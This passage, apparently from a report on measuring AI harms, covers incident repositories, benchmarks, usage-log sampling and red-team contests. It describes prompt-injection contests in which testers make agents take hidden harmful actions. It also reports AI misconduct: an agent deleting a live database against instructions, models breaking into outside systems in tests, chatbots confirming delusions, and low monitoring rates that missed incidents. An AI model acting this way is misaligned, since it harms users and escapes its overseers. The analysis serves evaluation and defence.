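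Some proposals try to keep companies candid while still allowing scrutiny. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from an AI policy institute, recommends trying out legal protections for companies that report early, along with mandatory reports of near misses and independent investigations of serious cases. NHTSA's method of withholding specific fields and publishing the rest would suit evaluators better than annual totals, because evaluators need individual, dated cases. But companies can redact the written account, which is often the most useful part.

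For now, the best public evidence about the Hugging Face breach comes from disclosures that no law required. OpenAI published its own report and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it limited their investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, even though it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A reference set can use their findings as labels for those 18 days, but it has to rely on OpenAI's account for anything earlier.

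## Public incident repositories

Most AI failures are not subject to any reporting law, so an evaluator who needs individual, dated cases often starts with a public incident repository, such as the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor or AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). These repositories cover every industry, and anyone can search them. But a case appears in one only after passing all six filters between a harm and a public record, and the editors seldom know more about it than the news coverage reported.

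### How cases get in

Readers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every factual claim. An evaluator who uses an entry therefore still has to read the linked reports and judge the evidence.

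In September 2026 the newest entry in the AI Incident Database was incident 1697 and the newest report was number 7977, though these are serial numbers, not exact counts. The editors add some incidents years after they were first reported. Incident 1690, added that month, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, but the news story behind it dates from October 2022. Counting by date of entry would put it in the wrong year. An evaluator looking for violations by an AI system would exclude the case, because the officer misused a system that apparently worked as designed.

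According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the automated monitor draws on Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, first from a summary and then article by article. Each event gets the most common label among its articles. If one article reports that a bank's chatbot cost a customer money and two discuss what such chatbots might do, the event is labeled a hazard despite the customer's loss. The OECD does not verify the articles.

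A model then compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and decides whether to merge them. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

AIAAIC, like the AI Incident Database, is curated by hand, but it accepts controversies as well as incidents. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to reclassify the AI Incident Database's reports by type and severity of harm. It contains no new cases, so a trend that appears in both the Tracker and the database is not independent evidence.

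### Why the counts differ

Suppose a newspaper reports in March that a bank's AI agent denied three customers their right to dispute a payment, and one of them sues in June. The AI Incident Database would normally treat the lawsuit as part of the original incident and have one entry. The OECD's monitor would probably have two, because the lawsuit falls outside its four-day window. A repository that gave every victim an entry would have three.

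To make all three repositories comparable, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, dropped OECD entries that reported no actual harm or in which AI played no part, then merged records of the same event. When in doubt, they kept records separate, because a wrong merge would erase an incident rather than just leave a duplicate. This left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026.

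The OECD's raw numbers are much larger. Its description of the monitor gives two different figures for new incidents and hazards, about 10 a day and about 30 a day. Even at 10 a day, the monitor would add more entries in two years than the 6,129 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues drew from it for the whole period.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents, a total six times as high. About two-thirds of the reports came from one commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI. The dataset also covers potential harms, which Allmendinger and colleagues excluded.

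The rule for merging reports matters as much as the sources. Zhang and colleagues' software adds a report to a group only if it matches every report already there. When they tried a looser rule that required only one match, chains of matches pulled more than 260,000 reports into a single group. The strict rule instead splits some incidents into several groups. On test reports whose correct grouping was known, it produced 476 groups for 351 incidents. If it splits incidents equally often in the full collection, the 54,386 groups represent about 40,000 incidents.

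| Collection | Size | What one unit is |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | About 1,700 incidents | An event or continuing episode, as editors define it |
| AIAAIC | More than 4,500 reports | A report of an incident or controversy |
| OECD monitor | About 10 or 30 new entries a day | A cluster of news articles about an incident or hazard |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001 incidents | A harmful event or episode, merged across all three repositories |
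| Zhang and colleagues | 54,386 incidents | A group of news reports that all match one another |

### How news coverage shapes the record

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the repositories miss incidents that the media don't report and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The number of Chinese reports in *RiskNet* suggests how much an English-language search can miss, although the exact proportion depends on which archives the researchers obtained.

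Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings. These companies have so many users that they would have many incidents even if the press covered all companies equally. But an offensive reply from Google's chatbot makes international news, while the same reply from a regional bank's chatbot may go unreported. Without exposure figures, an evaluator can't tell how much of the 76% is due to wide use and how much to press attention.

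Of the 9,001 merged incidents, 3,828 involve malicious use, such as scams and deepfakes, and 1,706 of those don't identify any organisation that supplied or deployed the AI. Such entries are useful for deciding what kind of test to build, but they can't provide labelled cases for a particular product.

When journalists combine separate events into one story, they can leave out the details that editors need to create separate entries, according to Paeth and colleagues. For example, the AI Incident Database counts a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which followed more than a dozen fatal accidents, as one incident. The accidents within it may be impossible to tell apart. The editors have proposed a category called a "variant" for repeated failures of the same system that have the same causes as a known incident and produce similar harm. This category suits chatbots, which can give the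 same wrong answer to thousands of people.

Trends in coverage are also easy to misread. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. A falling share doesn't mean that a harm has become less common. For example, if a surge in deepfake stories raises the yearly total from 100 to 200 while privacy stories stay at 50, privacy's share falls from half to a quarter.

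Companies could fill many of these gaps from their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that he founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would contribute cases, but that after eight years they have not done so as he wanted. He blames the same legal risk that discourages candour in mandatory reports. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

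### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry*, published in September 2026, covers a narrower field in more detail. It searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, academic papers, news and court records, and found 602 candidates. It linked candidates that had similar titles or shared identifiers, sources or dates, reviewed each link by hand, and merged 115 duplicates. The remaining 487 records each have a retrievable source and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event. The registry excludes another 52 leads that had no retrievable source.

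The registry separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after its user repeatedly told it not to change anything, which is a realised harm. A month earlier, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry lists that case as demonstrated because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

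| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the field | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Vulnerability disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

Realised harm occurred in 179 of the 202 field events and safety failures, but in only 5 of the 285 vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations. One of those five was a demonstration that ran code on the computers of 16 people who had not consented.

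These shares follow from how each kind of event becomes public. Researchers usually publish a vulnerability to stop it from hurting anyone, so nearly all of these records involve no harm. An event in the field usually attracts attention because something went wrong, and people seldom report a safeguard that held. The overall 38% averages the two groups, weighted by how many records of each the registry contains. If researchers disclosed another 200 vulnerabilities and four of them had harmed someone, the overall share would fall to 27% without any agent becoming safer.

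Estimating deployment risk would require a different denominator, such as the number of tasks that agents carried out, which the registry doesn't have. The registry also counts each attack campaign as one record, however many victims there were, so its shares don't show what proportion of affected people suffered harm.

The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Someone suffered harm in 81 of them, or 24%. A single security research site supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm, and removing it raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest sources excludes 170 records, only 14 of which involve realised harm, and raises the share to 40%. The result therefore depends strongly on a few prolific publishers, and the 40% is no closer to the true risk than the 24%.

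The same problem can create a misleading pattern. Realised harm appears in 8% of the records about assistants, the least independent kind of agent, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap largely reflects the mix of record types. Only 7 of the 83 assistant records are field events or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 records for fully autonomous agents. Within those two categories, harm occurred in 6 of 7 assistant cases and 30 of 33 autonomous ones, nearly the same share. Autonomy may well increase risk, but these records can't establish that it does.

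### The InjecAgent audit

The registry is more useful for finding gaps in a test suite, because one well-documented failure is enough to show that a suite omits something. The registry's creators compared it with InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark for agents that use tools such as email and web browsers. InjecAgent's 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might ask the agent to use with each of 62 attacks. All of them test indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in material that the agent reads.

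The registry contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, and 87 of them caused harm. They include cases where agents ran destructive commands or published material that nobody had told them to publish. InjecAgent has no cases of this kind. The bank's 200 false statements about customers' rights also involve no attacker, so a perfect InjecAgent score would not be evidence that the bank's agent avoids them.

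The 1,054 cases also cover only three of the registry's twelve system categories: workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents. This result is less certain because it depends on how the researchers matched the benchmark's tools to the categories.

InjecAgent's designers set out to test one kind of attack, so the omission of failures without attackers isn't a flaw. It becomes a problem when someone treats a good score as evidence that an agent is safe in general. To cover those failures, testers would have to vary the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of the systems it works on and what happens when something breaks. The registry's creators work for a company that sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest they disclose.

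### RealHarm, a repository turned into a test

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) used real incidents as test cases. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources and kept 68 conversations in which a text chatbot misbehaved. They wrote a safe version of each by changing only the chatbot's replies. They then ran ten moderation systems, which are programs that flag harmful messages, on both sets. For comparison, they asked three general-purpose language models to do the same.

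The paper's false-positive rates are false alarms divided by all flagged conversations, so the table below recalculates them with the 68 safe conversations as the denominator.

| System | Unsafe conversations detected (of 68) | Safe conversations flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
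| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| *GPT-4o* | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro* | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The moderation systems missed many failures partly because they lacked the necessary information. Misinformation was the most common hazard, accounting for more than a third of the reviewed incidents, and a filter without access to the facts can't detect that a polite, confident answer is false. The three language models did better, but they were given a description of RealHarm's hazard categories and each conversation as a whole. Their training data may also have included reports of some of these well-publicised cases. All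 three models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

The scoring also favored some filters more than the table shows. If a system couldn't process a whole conversation, Le Jeune and colleagues counted an unsafe conversation as detected when any message, including the user's, triggered the filter. For the safe versions, they checked only the chatbot's messages. A filter that flagged a provocative question regardless of the answer could therefore be credited with a detection without risking a false alarm.

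Even the two perfect false-alarm scores don't show that a large service would have few false alarms. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 68 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.4%. At the bank, a 4.4% rate would produce roughly 440,000 false alarms a year. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using RealHarm as a quantitative benchmark.

RealHarm could include a case only if someone had published the conversation or a large part of it. Usually, a user would have had to notice the failure, save the text and want others to see it. This favours short, shocking exchanges with well-known chatbots, such as Microsoft's Tay denying the Holocaust, over spoken advice and private conversations that turn harmful over months. It also excludes most of the bank's violations, because the customers never notice them.

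RealHarm narrows the selection further by defining harm as damage to the company that deploys the chatbot. In almost 90% of its incidents, the main damage was to that company's reputation. This definition may miss harm to customers that nobody discovers, such as when a bank's agent saves the bank money by talking customers out of valid claims.

### What benchmarks and company filings miss

A benchmark that scores outputs one at a time would miss many of the harms in the repositories, because those harms don't come from a single bad output. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns one main cause to each of its 1,331 child-related incidents. It attributes 779 to the way people or institutions deployed and governed the system, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's technical failures and 59 to the handling of private data.

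Three of its cases show how a system can pass a benchmark and still be involved in serious harm:

- In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls had never used the app, so no safeguard aimed at its users could have protected them.
- A fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. No single message has to break a safety rule for a relationship like that to end in harm.
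- At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The error itself was ordinary, but nobody checked the alert before the police responded.

The imbalance between deployment and model failures is less certain than it appears from the totals. The researchers inferred causes from public reports, without benchmarking the systems involved, and they call their findings about causes provisional. It is easier to tell from such reports what a school did than what went wrong inside a model. Some of the classifications are also debatable. The 779 deployment failures include 146 cases of overreliance or misleadingly humanlike design, and a developer could change some of that behaviour by retraining the model. Counting all 146 as model failures would raise that category's share from 15% to 26%, still a minority of incidents.

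The mix of recorded harms also depends on which repositories supply the incidents. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of the 1,331 incidents, AIAAIC supplied 141, and the AI Incident Database supplied 47. Sexualised images are the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 cases, but they leave evidence that police and journalists can describe.

Company filings are an incomplete check on the repositories, even though American securities law requires listed companies to disclose important risks and punishes misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors before and after each one. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing.

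Coverage depended on the type of harm. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as inaccurate answers and crashes, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. Alphabet's filings had already warned of "harmful content" when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and no filing mentioned a risk of that type. Companies have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the difference doesn't show that Alphabet broke the law.

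Disclosure has become broader, with the share of incidents whose risk type went unmentioned falling from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But a general warning about harmful content counts as covering every incident of that kind, so an evaluator can learn little about individual cases from this improvement. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (under 2%).

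Company filings can't confirm most repository entries, and an incident's absence from them doesn't mean it didn't happen. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no AI harm.

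## Companies' own usage logs

A company's usage logs can include conversations in which nothing went wrong, which news reports and complaints rarely mention. Logs are therefore the only source that can provide both the number of violations and the total amount of use. For example, OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent could only have come from its own traffic.

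Logs also contain harms that nobody reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to rule-breaking content. Across its policies, these estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports.

But someone still has to find the violations, such as the invented bank's 200 among 10 million conversations a year.

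### Searching in stages

Reading every conversation carefully would cost too much, so a company can search in stages. A cheap filter, such as a keyword search or a small language model, discards most conversations. A stronger model compares the rest with a written definition of the violation, and people read the ones it flags. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the discarded conversations to learn what the search missed.

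That random check is weak for rare harms. Suppose the bank's filter flags 100,000 conversations as high-risk, and these contain 160 of the 200 violations. The other 40 are spread among the remaining 9.9 million conversations. Lawyers then read 10,000 conversations from each group.

They read one in ten conversations in the high-risk group and find about 16 violations, which they multiply by ten to get the correct figure of 160. They have only a 4% chance of finding any violation among the discarded conversations. If they find none, their estimate for the whole year is 160, but by the rule of three, there could be up to about 3,000 more. If they find one, it counts as 990 violations, and the estimate rises to 1,150.

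Over many samples, these estimates would average 200. Pinterest uses the same principle. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a model's risk score, but it never falls to zero. Dobi and colleagues then weight each selected item by the inverse of that chance, so a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. In Pinterest's daily runs, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. But favouring high scores too strongly can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, an extreme setting made the confidence interval almost three times as wide as a moderate one did, because a few items accounted for most of the total weight.

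### Why most alarms are false

At the bank, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise about 10,180 alarms a year, but only 180 of them (1.8%) would be correct. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.998% for half of its alarms to be correct.

A detector like this is still very useful if people check its alarms. At two minutes each, the lawyers could read all 10,180 alarms in about 340 hours and confirm 180 violations, whereas 5,000 hours of random reading might find only one. But counting unchecked alarms as violations would overstate the number of violations at the bank about fiftyfold.

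False alarms can distort results even when violations are much more common than at the bank. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a violation makes up 0.1% of views. If the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content, about half of what it flags is harmless. Missed violations distort the estimate less, since missing 10% of them lowers it by only 10%. Pinterest therefore designs its instructions to the labelling model mainly to avoid false alarms.

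### The Rogan-Gladen correction

When nobody can read the alarms, an evaluator can try to correct the count mathematically. The flagged share of conversations consists of detected violations and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which its two namesakes published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

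prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that grade other models' output. People label a calibration set, and the evaluator uses it to estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

The bank's detector flags 0.1018% of conversations. Subtracting the 0.1% expected from false alarms leaves 0.0018%, and dividing by 0.899 gives 0.002%, or 200 violations. This matches the true number because the evaluator knows the exact specificity. The table shows what happens if the evaluator assumes a specificity of 99.9% but the true figure is slightly different. The true number of violations is 200 in every row.

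| True specificity | Conversations flagged | Corrected estimate of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 99.91% | 9,180 | −910 |
| 99.90% | 10,180 | 200 |
| 99.89% | 11,180 | 1,310 |

An error of 0.01 percentage points thus raises the estimate from 200 to about 1,300 or pushes it below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false-positive rate.

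A bigger calibration set helps, but not enough. To measure specificity to within 0.01 percentage points at 95% confidence, the lawyers would have to label about 380,000 harmless conversations. That would take nearly 13,000 hours, and the estimate could still be off by 1,100 in either direction.

Small calibration sets can also make comparisons between groups inconclusive. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied the correction separately to two groups, with 48 calibration cases for each. The corrected difference between the groups could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the test didn't show which group had the higher rate.

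The correction also becomes unstable as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), and it breaks down for a detector that never flags anything, because a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1 make the formula divide zero by zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a real example from an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in a scripted test, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a set of 220 test conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. The system ignored those notes because its developers had designed it to fail a conversation only for a technical breakdown or the violation of a fixed rule.

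The bank's estimate would be much safer if people checked the alarms. If the lawyers read all 10,180 alarms and confirm 180 violations, the detector's specificity no longer matters, and dividing 180 by the 90% sensitivity gives an estimated total of 200 violations. If the evaluator measured that sensitivity on only ten known violations, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, which puts the total between 180 and about 330.

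This method requires the known violations to resemble the unknown ones. Suppose the ten known violations came from customers who argued with the agent, and the detector catches only 30% of all violations because most customers don't argue. The lawyers would confirm 60 violations, divide by 0.9 and estimate a total of 67, about a third of the true 200.

### Anthropic's search for break-ins

A large search can fail to show how often a harm occurs in ordinary conversations. In 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and all the cases it found came from cybersecurity tests, not from customer use.

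The first scan, of roughly 141,000 evaluation runs, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which was seven months old when it was found. Anthropic had relied on a search by an AI agent because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The missed transcripts were never checked for violations, so a detector that was better at recognising break-ins would not have found the fourth incident either.

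The wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding all four again is only weak evidence that the search was sensitive, because the 95% confidence interval for four out of four runs from about 40% to 100%. These cases were also a fairly easy test, because Anthropic already knew about them and all four came from exercises built by the same outside company. The result doesn't rule out milder incidents.

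Routine monitoring was unlikely to have caught the break-ins. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed Anthropic's August risk report, the company sampled only 0.2% of activity for monitoring in the category where the incidents happened. The first three incidents comprised six runs, since one model attacked the same target in four of them. Random sampling at that rate would have had about a 1.2% chance of including at least one of the six. A model's own account of what it is doing can also mislead automated reviewers, even when they receive the right transcript.

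### Harmful patterns in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million randomly sampled user conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. A small model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A stronger model then rated those on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

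The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In 0.048%, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. Another 0.018% contained signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. These signs are closer to actual harm, though the researchers' only evidence was what users wrote.

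The choice of exposure also affects the rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers.

To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, making 350 ratings. The model gave the same rating in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. Random guesses on a four-level scale would also fall within one level more than half the time, which makes the second figure less impressive. In a separate check, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the stronger model would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

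False alarms are a more serious concern for the 0.076% figure. It represents about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that reached the stronger model. If that model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 100 as severe, its errors could account for the entire figure. A validation set of 50 conversations can't rule this out, since even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 6%.

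The researchers also couldn't check the flagged conversations by hand, because their privacy rules kept anyone from reading them. They describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise rates. They think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low, because users may never realise what happened or may not return to mention it. Any false alarms among the flagged conversations would push those figures up.

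Complaints would be a poor substitute, because users may be pleased when Claude confirms their false beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average.

### What logs leave out

Companies delete logs, often for good reasons. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues had to study trends in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, which the company keeps longer. The share of these conversations with potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. But the kind of people who leave ratings may also have changed, so the increase may not reflect ordinary use.

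Studies may also exclude whole groups of users. When Anthropic let outside researchers study its data in 2026, it included only conversations from its consumer plans, not those from business accounts or the API, which other companies use to build products on its models. If the invented bank had built its agent on the API, the study would have missed all 200 violations.

Even a complete transcript usually ends before the harm occurs. A bank's log can show that its AI agent told a customer she had no right to dispute a payment, but not whether she then gave up her claim. To find out, an evaluator would have to match the conversation with the bank's dispute records or ask her.

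Sometimes a company never creates the record that an evaluator needs. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off the filters that block help with biological weapons and stopped the system from recording flags or sending them to reviewers. It affected platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback, where around 50,000 people had access to Claude and generated about 133 million exchanges. An evaluator who counted flags from those eleven months would have found none and could have mistaken that for evidence that no one had misused Claude.

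Anthropic still had the original transcripts, so it could later search them with a newer model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Their review is good evidence about the 62, but it doesn't show how many harmful conversations the model failed to flag.

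An evaluator should therefore ask for original transcripts as well as flags, and for a record of which detectors were running on which dates. Some activity may have no transcripts. According to rud.is, one incident in Anthropic's August report involved an employee whose AI use the company had not logged.

### Control of access and privacy

Most people outside AI companies can't check the companies' usage logs. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of general-purpose models, so a few companies hold much of the data on exposure. The researchers suggest that insurers work with those providers to track how much their policyholders use AI.

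Companies choose which results from their logs to publish. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation, in the first half of 2026. That number doesn't give a rate without a measure of exposure. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel on such company data: "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

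There is also a strong case against opening the logs. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed included accounts of sexual abuse, suicidal thoughts and domestic violence, and people might stop seeking help if they expected strangers to read what they wrote. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, since a detailed story can still identify someone.

Anthropic tried a compromise in a pilot with researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them about roughly 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only categories, descriptions and totals. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and material that might help people misuse Claude, but couldn't block unflattering findings. Anthropic still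 made the final decision on which data to share, and it removed or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories it reviewed for each group.

The privacy protections seem to have worked. Anthropic gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they couldn't. But the same protections make mistakes hard to find. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford data because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading categories, and the researchers couldn't read the conversations to check. The researchers had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading results with Claude because people use it differently.

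The method is especially poor for counting rare harms. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions tend to overstate safety problems, and that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one even where none exists. The system also drops any category with too few conversations or users. At the bank's rate, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about five violations, which could easily fall below the minimum. Anthropic plans to raise that minimum substantially, which would protect users better but hide more rare harms.

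Companies can grant access more easily when no customers are involved. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the break-ins gives METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

For customer conversations, the bank could let an outside evaluator define the violation and choose the random sample. Reviewers bound by confidentiality would read the conversations and give the evaluator only the labels. The evaluator would learn the rate without seeing anyone's messages, but would still need proof that the bank had drawn the sample from complete logs.

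## Red-team results

An evaluator who can't see a company's logs can still try to make its system fail. Suppose a tester gets the invented bank's agent to tell her that she can't dispute a card payment. She has proved that the violation is possible with that version of the agent, those settings and that conversation. Her test doesn't measure how often customers would run into it, and nobody has lost money. The Agent Incident Registry therefore separates demonstrated failures from realised harm.

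### A contest with 272,000 attempts

In an early large exercise, crowd workers provoked harmful replies from chatbots (Ganguli and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). Recent contests target agents that can act on what they read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest with a $40,000 prize pool, hosted by the AI security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

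The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In each, an agent was doing an ordinary task, such as checking a user's email, and the tester controlled one piece of the material the agent would read. The tester usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent message as read, without revealing this in its final reply. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

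Testers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2% of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models still fail. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists rates from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models for a November 2026 contest.

The 3.2% depends on the choice of denominator. Testers could see how an agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. Dividing the successes by submissions instead gives 12.8%.

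Neither figure estimates how often real attacks succeed. The testers could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, whereas a real attacker would often have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to such attacks. That claim is too strong, because the best attacker could do better than the average of hundreds of people. Many successful attacks also failed when the researchers reran them on the same model.

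Contests have an advantage over fixed sets of test prompts because contestants keep adapting to new defences. Real attackers do the same, according to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, a US government centre that helped analyse the data.

### What moves a success rate

A few skilled testers can account for much of a result. Dziemian and colleagues found that one person produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios. Without that person, several models might have looked safer. In Gray Swan's tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 testers succeeded at least once.

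Testers' instructions determine which failures they look for. If a bank pays testers to make its agent transfer money, they have no reason to check whether the agent states the law correctly.

Rewards also affect what red-team results can show. In a 2025 contest with the UK AI Security Institute, Gray Swan ranked testers by their number of unique successes and then by speed, so testers gained nothing by finding out whether the same attack works one time in two or one time in 50. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a smaller contest in which people tried to make a payment agent send money to unapproved recipients. Nobody won the $5,000 prize for the hardest level. By the rule of three, 853 failed attacks are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.35%, and that limit applies only to the kind of people a $6,500 prize pool attracted. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming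 contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunched contest offers $300,000, which may draw stronger attackers.

Results also depend on when testers stop. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time, and each tester repeats it until it succeeds. Dividing all successes by all attempts still gives about 10%. But averaging the testers' individual success rates gives about 26%, because a tester who succeeds on the first attempt has a rate of 100%. Similarly, if organisers keep a contest open until every model has failed, their stopping rule guarantees that result.

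How judges define success can change both the success rates and the comparison between models. The contest's figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and that its reply also met the judges' conditions in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 took the action in roughly 2% of attempts, and its reply met the conditions in about a quarter of those. If the judges had ignored the replies, Gemini's rate would have been about eight times Claude's instead of 17 times.

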